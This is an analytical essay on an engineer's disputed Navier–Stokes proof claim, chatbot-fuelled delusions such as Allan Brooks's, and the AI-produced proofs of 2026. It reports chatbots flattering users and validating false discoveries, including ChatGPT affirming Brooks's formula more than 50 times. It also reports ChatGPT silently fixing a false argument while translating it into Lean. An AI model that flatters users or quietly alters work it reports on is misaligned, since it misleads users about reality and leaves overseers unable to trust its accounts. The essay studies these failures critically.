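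This shows that the loop can occur between two language models, but the "user" was only a model told to act paranoid, and some of the chatbots had instructions to encourage the paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the study can reveal little about human thinking and that much of their proposal is speculative. Two of them, both clinicians, have seen similar patterns in British patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

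Studies of real conversations have found the same features. Augustin and colleagues summarize an analysis of 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot conversations had turned delusional. More than 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic, and more than 45% of all messages had delusional content. But the researchers chose conversations that had gone wrong, so their figures don't measure how often the same flattery does no harm.

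A larger study covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Where the chatbot risked distorting a user's view of reality, the main mechanism was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision (giving specific details about things nobody could know). Users often asked for validation but rarely used the chatbot to test whether a belief was true. Confirmatory prompts like the ones Jones attributed to Budden are therefore common and are poor evidence of psychosis.

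PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* reports a study in JAMA Psychiatry of how chatbots answer people who express delusions. The 26-fold figure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the free version failed. The tests also concerned mental health, and a model that handles a persecutory delusion badly may still be good at spotting a false lemma. In the one study of this kind covered by the August review, chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions that users expressed indirectly. A mistaken proof is probably even harder to recognize as a warning sign, because asking for help with an unsolved problem is normal.

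Much of this account is about loneliness and emotional attachment, and nobody has reported either in Budden's case. But Dohnány and colleagues cite a general-knowledge experiment in which people's beliefs shifted more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent and less when they saw it as conscious. Trust in a chatbot's intelligence could affect an engineer who thinks of ChatGPT purely as a powerful tool.

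### Allan Brooks's formula

Allan Brooks, a Canadian, is the best-documented case of someone who believed he had made a mathematical discovery with a chatbot. The New York Times reported his story in August 2025. After watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Over the next 21 days he spent about 300 hours talking to the chatbot and became convinced that he had made a major discovery.

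Olisaeloka and colleagues describe an unnamed man, almost certainly Brooks, who believed he had invented a groundbreaking formula. He had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis but developed extreme fixation, anxiety, paranoia, insomnia and loss of appetite.

Brooks did try to check. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and each time it told him that it was. A short calculation shows how little those answers were worth. Suppose that a chatbot always says "yes" when a discovery is real and also says "yes" 99% of the time when it isn't. Each "yes" then multiplies the odds that the discovery is real by 1/0.99, and 50 of them multiply the odds by

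(1/0.99)⁵⁰ ≈ 1.65.

A discovery that started with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real now has about a 1 in 600 chance. Even that estimate is too high because it treats the answers as independent, when each answer in a single long conversation influences the next.

Asking a different chatbot helped Brooks give up the belief, according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis*. The second chatbot didn't have weeks of enthusiastic conversation to build on. He later wrote to ChatGPT that it had "truly failed" in its purpose.

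Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, studied Brooks's whole conversation with the model, which was about a million words long. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the model had been "running on overdrive" to agree with Brooks (Fortune, 2025). After the case, OpenAI said it was changing ChatGPT to better detect signs of distress.

The evidence about Budden is very different, although both men credited ChatGPT with helping them solve something that experts had not.

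| | Brooks | Budden |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A question about pi | A famous problem that DeepMind was working on |
| Time with the chatbot | About 300 hours in 21 days | Unknown |
| Available conversation | About a million words, which outside experts studied | Some prompts he shared |
| Reported distress | Fixation, paranoia, insomnia, loss of appetite | None in the Lean thread or Jones's video |
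| Main check on the claim | The same chatbot, then another one | Lean, forum members and other critics |
| End of the belief | He gave it up | Unknown |

The most important difference between the two cases is how the work was checked. Brooks spent three weeks consulting a chatbot whose answers kept affirming his ideas. Budden posted his code publicly and worked on it in Lean, which kept rejecting it, and he took some of Glazer's advice on how to fix it. This doesn't prove that he doubted his main claim, but he was getting at least some correction from outside the loop of private agreement that Dohnány and colleagues describe.

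### Publicity for a startup

A publicity campaign would explain much of what Budden did in December. He announced a result and a deadline, then released fragments. He told his followers on X about the file he had sent to Glazer, drawing attention to something they couldn't inspect. The public bets gave people a reason to keep watching.

Other companies have made similar claims. According to Aphyr, a blog that criticized Prothean Systems' Navier–Stokes paper, the company had earlier claimed to pass all 400 tests on an AI benchmark that had only 120. The company did not claim the prize money for that result and seems to have dropped the claim before moving on to Navier–Stokes.

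Lean was a strange choice if Budden wanted only publicity, because anyone could run his code and see it fail. A vague paper would have taken critics much longer to refute. Budden also played down the one file that compiled, and he kept working on the code after the deadline for his paper. He may have welcomed the attention and also believed in the proof.

### Overconfidence outside one's field

Budden's claim can be explained without illness or dishonesty. People were producing false Navier–Stokes proofs every few months long before ChatGPT existed. Budden had real achievements in machine learning, and success in one technical field can make another look easier than it is. He knew enough to give a chatbot sophisticated instructions, but had no known training in differential equations to help him judge its answers.

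This old mistake is easier and faster to make with a chatbot. An amateur once had to write the whole false proof alone and might have got stuck, but a chatbot now writes the difficult passages in the style of a specialist. Dohnány and colleagues note that users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are, and that chatbots sound confident whether or not they are right.

Jones's description of people who confuse their own expertise with ChatGPT's fits overconfidence better than psychosis. Overconfidence explains what happened later less well, since ordinary overconfidence should fade once experts object. But by January 5, Budden had faced objections for only about two weeks, and people often take longer than that to give up a public claim.

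### A gamble on better models

Perhaps Budden knew that the proof was unfinished and expected the models to complete it. That expectation had some basis in December 2025, because models were improving quickly and Hassabis had reportedly also expected a solution soon. OpenAI's system solved the problem nine months later.

The wording of the $10,000 bet supports this reading. The bet was that Budden "will upload a paper", a prediction he could make without already having the proof. Rute's impression that Budden was writing all the code at the last minute also fits. A programmer used to shipping products might announce a release date and expect to fix the remaining bugs by then.

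If this was the plan, he was right about the direction of progress but badly wrong about the date. The answer he was pursuing would also have mattered. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Córdoba as saying that ten years earlier "nobody believed" the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity, but expert opinion on blowup had begun to shift after computer simulations of the Euler equations in 2013. Betting on blowup rather than regularity would have followed that shift.

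The gamble doesn't excuse the announcement. If Budden expected to have a proof soon, he should have said that instead of presenting his first file, which didn't compile, as a Lean proof.

### Why a false proof and a bet are not enough

Psychiatrists generally define a delusion as a belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. A mistaken belief alone is not a delusion, even if it concerns something important. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Other mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found the mistake. Nobody concluded from this that Kempe or his readers had been mentally ill.

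The bets don't prove that Budden was delusional either, because a promoter, an overconfident amateur or a gambler would also have had a reason to make them.

Jones's test of whether someone refuses to accept the judgment of his peers is closer to the clinical definition, because it concerns how a person responds to evidence. But it would also apply to the two outsiders Rute remembered, whose unreadable proofs turned out to be correct. For anyone who can't follow the mathematics, being told "the experts disagree" is also weaker evidence than being shown a false step, and Budden's critics couldn't show one without a complete argument to check.

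The explanations do make different predictions about evidence that may still exist:

| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Complete, dated chat logs | Whether his certainty grew as the chatbot agreed, or was there from the start |
| Private messages from before the announcement | Whether he doubted the proof while promoting it, as the publicity explanation predicts |
| Company plans or messages to investors | Whether the announcement was part of a marketing campaign |
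| His own estimate of the odds in December | Whether he saw the bets as a gamble on unfinished work |
| His response to a specific mathematical error | Whether he could give up the claim, as an overconfident person eventually would |

More than one explanation could be true at once. A founder might start with a gamble, become more confident as ChatGPT praised the draft, and enjoy the publicity throughout. Budden's chat logs would be the most useful evidence because they would show the order of events. Brooks's logs made it possible to reconstruct his three weeks almost hour by hour. Even complete logs would not support a diagnosis, which would require a clinical examination. Budden has no duty to undergo one or to publish the result.

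## September to November 2026: the problem is solved with AI

Eight months after Budden wrote that he still meant to finish his Lean code, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. On September 8, 2026, it released a proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, that a fluid can blow up under a smooth outside force. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of blowup with no outside force. They had also relied heavily on AI. Both proofs have Lean versions that anyone can check.

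### How the two proofs work

When an outside force is allowed, Clay requires it to be smooth. Anyone can invent an incompressible flow that speeds up to infinity, put it into the first Navier–Stokes equation and define the force f as whatever is left over, so that the equation holds. But that force normally becomes infinite too. OpenAI constructed a flow in which the separate terms of the equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

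The flow is a vortex that starts from rest. Fluid spirals in toward an axis and escapes along it in both directions, while the core keeps getting thinner. When the time left before the singularity has fallen by a factor of 10,000, the core is about 100 times thinner, spins slightly more than 100 times as fast, and has about a hundredth of the energy. The hardest part is the ring where the core meets the calmer fluid outside, because holding the flow together there would take an infinite force. OpenAI's agents put small ripples in the ring. A tiny outside force starts each ripple, the difference in speed between neighboring layers of fluid amplifies it, and friction eventually damps it. Before they die out, the ripples carry momentum to where it is needed, so the force no longer has to be infinite.

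Buckmaster and Alpöge took a different route for the unforced case. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they used a computer to build an approximate flow that is "discretely self-similar", and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. A discretely self-similar flow repeats itself at regular steps, each time smaller and faster. If each repetition were half the size of the last and twice as fast, it would take a quarter of the time. A first cycle of one second would then lead to infinitely many cycles in

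1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds,

and the speed would double in each. Specialists had long seen this as a possible way to a singularity. The DeepMind team's very precise numerical work in 2025 had a similar purpose, although its candidates were for other equations.

The September release led to a dispute over credit. OpenAI had started work after hearing rumors about Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress on related equations, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from drafts the pair had put into its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before its release, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

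### What the proofs mean for Budden's theorem

OpenAI's proof establishes statement C, blowup in all of space with a force allowed. All the motion stays inside a bounded region, so the same flow also fits in a periodic box, which gives statement D. Either statement would be enough to solve the Clay problem.

The proof left A and B, the two regularity statements, open. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest without a force, so its starting flow is the easiest possible case of regularity. The theorem also doesn't cover what would happen if the force were switched off just before the singularity, with the violent flow at that moment as a new starting point. The vortex needs new ripples on ever smaller scales, and the force has to start them. For ten weeks, it was still possible that every unforced flow stays smooth.

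The November proof ruled out that possibility. An unforced blowup in all of space makes A false, and one in a periodic box makes B false. Tao's short notice doesn't specify which setting the proof covers, or whether it covers both.

If Budden was claiming regularity, as Freeman understood, and he meant the usual unforced problem in the setting of the November proof, his theorem was false. A Lean proof of the correctly stated theorem would contradict the proof that Lean has now accepted, so it could only succeed by relying on a bad axiom or a bug in Lean.

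If Budden meant blowup, he had the right answer. That would be weak evidence that he had a proof, since there were only two possible answers and the DeepMind team was already publicly looking for blowups.

Readers could judge the claim in January without knowing any of this, because the faults they found in Budden's files did not depend on which way the problem was later resolved.

### Budden's claim beside the two proofs

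| | Budden, December 2025 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steered the work | Budden | OpenAI's staff | The two mathematicians |
| AI used | ChatGPT 5.2, perhaps other chatbots | About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model | Heavy use, amount unknown |
| Written proof | None known | More than 160 pages | Public, but rough |
| Lean proof | One file of basic results compiled | Complete | Complete |
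| First expert reactions | Rejection within hours | Excitement and shock | Strategy broadly clear, write-up unfinished |

OpenAI's staff gave the agents a good deal of direction, though the company describes this as closer to managing a large research project than to supplying the mathematics. Staff gave the regularity statements to some groups of agents and the blowup statements to others, so nobody had to guess the answer in advance. They also tried easier problems first. When nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that the frictionless Euler equations can blow up without a force, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with the others.

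Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams' September results relied heavily on earlier work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had spent years building singular flows out of infinitely many layers, but the force they needed was too rough to satisfy Clay's conditions. Nobody has connected the equations Budden posted to this research program or any other.

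OpenAI used far more computing than Budden. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, about 100 years of work for a single agent. Budden had roughly 11 days between his announcement and the deadline of his $10,000 bet. To match that total, he would have had to run more than 3,000 chatbots continuously, each much weaker than OpenAI's agents. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Even the lower figure is more than the Clay prize, which OpenAI said it did not intend to claim.

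This comparison can't prove that Budden's method was hopeless, because a short proof that needs little computing may exist. But nobody has found one, and OpenAI's written argument is more than 160 pages long.

OpenAI also worked in a different order from Budden. Its agents finished the mathematical argument first, and then GPT-6 Astra, the company's best released model at the time, spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. Budden posted Lean code without a complete written argument, then spent at least two weeks trying to get it to compile. His complaints about Mathlib were partly justified, but by September an AI system with a finished proof could overcome such obstacles in less than a day.

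Budden's claim also seems to have accidentally helped produce the formal statement that OpenAI later proved, since that statement apparently grew out of Skrivan's draft of January 3.

Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, responded to OpenAI's announcement by telling Quanta Magazine, "I was thrilled that the problem was solved." Córdoba told Scientific American, "We're a little bit in shock."

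OpenAI's reputation may have helped persuade people to consider its proof, but Budden's former job at DeepMind had also helped him for a few hours. The bigger difference was that OpenAI's Lean proof worked, while Budden's first file had not compiled. Mathematicians became confident quickly in September mainly because Lean had accepted the proof. People still had to check that the formal statement meant what it should, but they had a complete file to check.

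### A correct proof that is hard to learn from

Two weeks after the release, mathematicians were still struggling with the written proof. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the...*, quotes James Maynard of Oxford as saying it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a leader of the DeepMind collaboration, said the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

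On September 3, while OpenAI's agents were still at work, Terence Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as a case study of how AI could hold a field back by solving its central problem. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and cannot do, so a proof in either direction would change little for them. The problem was valuable mainly because solving it was expected to produce ideas for further research. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

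By this standard, a correct proof can still disappoint. In January, people were asking a different question about Budden, which was whether he had a proof at all. A complete Lean file from him would have settled that even if nobody could follow it, but mathematicians might have learned as little from it as Maynard and Gómez-Serrano had so far learned from OpenAI's paper.

The November proof had a milder version of the same problem. Tao called the paper "technically human-readable" and thought its strategy was broadly clear, but wrote that it needed more work to be a proper, professionally written proof. Buckmaster had called the September paper on his and Alpöge's forced Euler result "AI slop". He said they had released it early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI.

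In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) published *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, which compares parts of OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds that they don't always prove the same thing. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But they argue that readers can't treat the code as a check of the written proof, because the AI system may have substituted a different step while translating it.

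One of their examples concerns an equation on a two-dimensional periodic surface. To bound the first m derivatives of its solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses m + 5. The paper therefore asserts slightly more than Lean checked. In this case the stronger bound can be confirmed by hand. Split the input into waves. For a wave of frequency k, taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies its size by about |k|ᵐ, and solving the equation can multiply it by another |k|. If m + 4 derivatives of the input are bounded, the wave's original size is at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Together these give

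|k|ᵐ × |k| × 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/|k|³.

In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near R is proportional to R, so together they contribute about R × 1/R³ = 1/R². The sum of 1/R² over R = 1, 2, 3 and so on is finite, so the paper's bound holds. The Lean proof used a looser estimate.

Their second example, the effect of pressure far from the vortex, is harder to dismiss. The Lean code proves a different bound from the written proof, by a different argument, and neither bound can easily be derived from the other, so someone would have to check the written version of that step separately. No reply from OpenAI to these criticisms has surfaced.

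Bastounis and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on a much simpler problem. They gave it a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

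If a chatbot fixes an argument without saying so while translating it into Lean, an author in Budden's position could easily be misled into thinking that Lean has confirmed the original. The theorem would still be true, and the author could fairly announce a proof of it. But the equations Budden posted in December could have been wrong even if a later Lean file was right, so readers would have had to check the two separately.

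### Whether Budden was right about AI

An AI system solved the problem less than nine months after Budden's announcement, so his confidence in AI looks much better now than it did in January. Anyone who rejected his claim because they thought language models could never do such mathematics was wrong about that.

But Budden had announced that he already had a solution, and the events of 2026 make that less likely. OpenAI began training the model behind its proof only on August 28, eight months after the deadline of Budden's bet, and describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. If one engineer could solve the problem with ChatGPT 5.2 in December, specialists using the same model should have had a good chance of solving it soon afterward. Buckmaster is such a specialist, and he and Alpöge were using language models on closely related questions at the time. Quanta Magazine quotes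 him as saying, "For most of the past year progress was slow." He and Alpöge did not have a Lean-verified result for the forced Euler equations until August 22.

Other accounts also date the change to well after Budden's claim. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* puts it at around the middle of May 2026, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The declaration describes a dramatic improvement in language models "over the last few months". Doubts about AI's promise on fluid blowup lasted until at least June, when Scientific American reported that new results challenged it.

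The skeptics on the Lean forum had mostly objected to Budden's files, not to the idea that AI could solve the problem. Skrivan came closest to dismissing AI with a remark in Freeman's thread about people who "lazily" ask a language model to solve famous problems, but that was mainly a complaint about lack of effort. Several others assumed that AI systems would work on Navier–Stokes. Eric Wieser suggested adding the known partial results to the new formal statement, because an AI system would probably reproduce those long before it made progress on the full problem, and might expose mistakes in the definitions by doing so.

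Eric Vergo came closest to predicting what happened. On January 3, he pointed out that the best model had been fairly inept at writing Lean proofs a year earlier, and asked how good models would be in another year, or in six months. He didn't think the Lean community was ready for the answer. He also approved of how the community had handled Budden, so he evidently saw no conflict between rejecting Budden's claim and expecting rapid progress.

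These were a few people on one forum. Some critics on X may well have mocked the idea of a chatbot solving a Millennium problem.

No comment by Budden on either proof has surfaced. If he responded, he probably did so on X.
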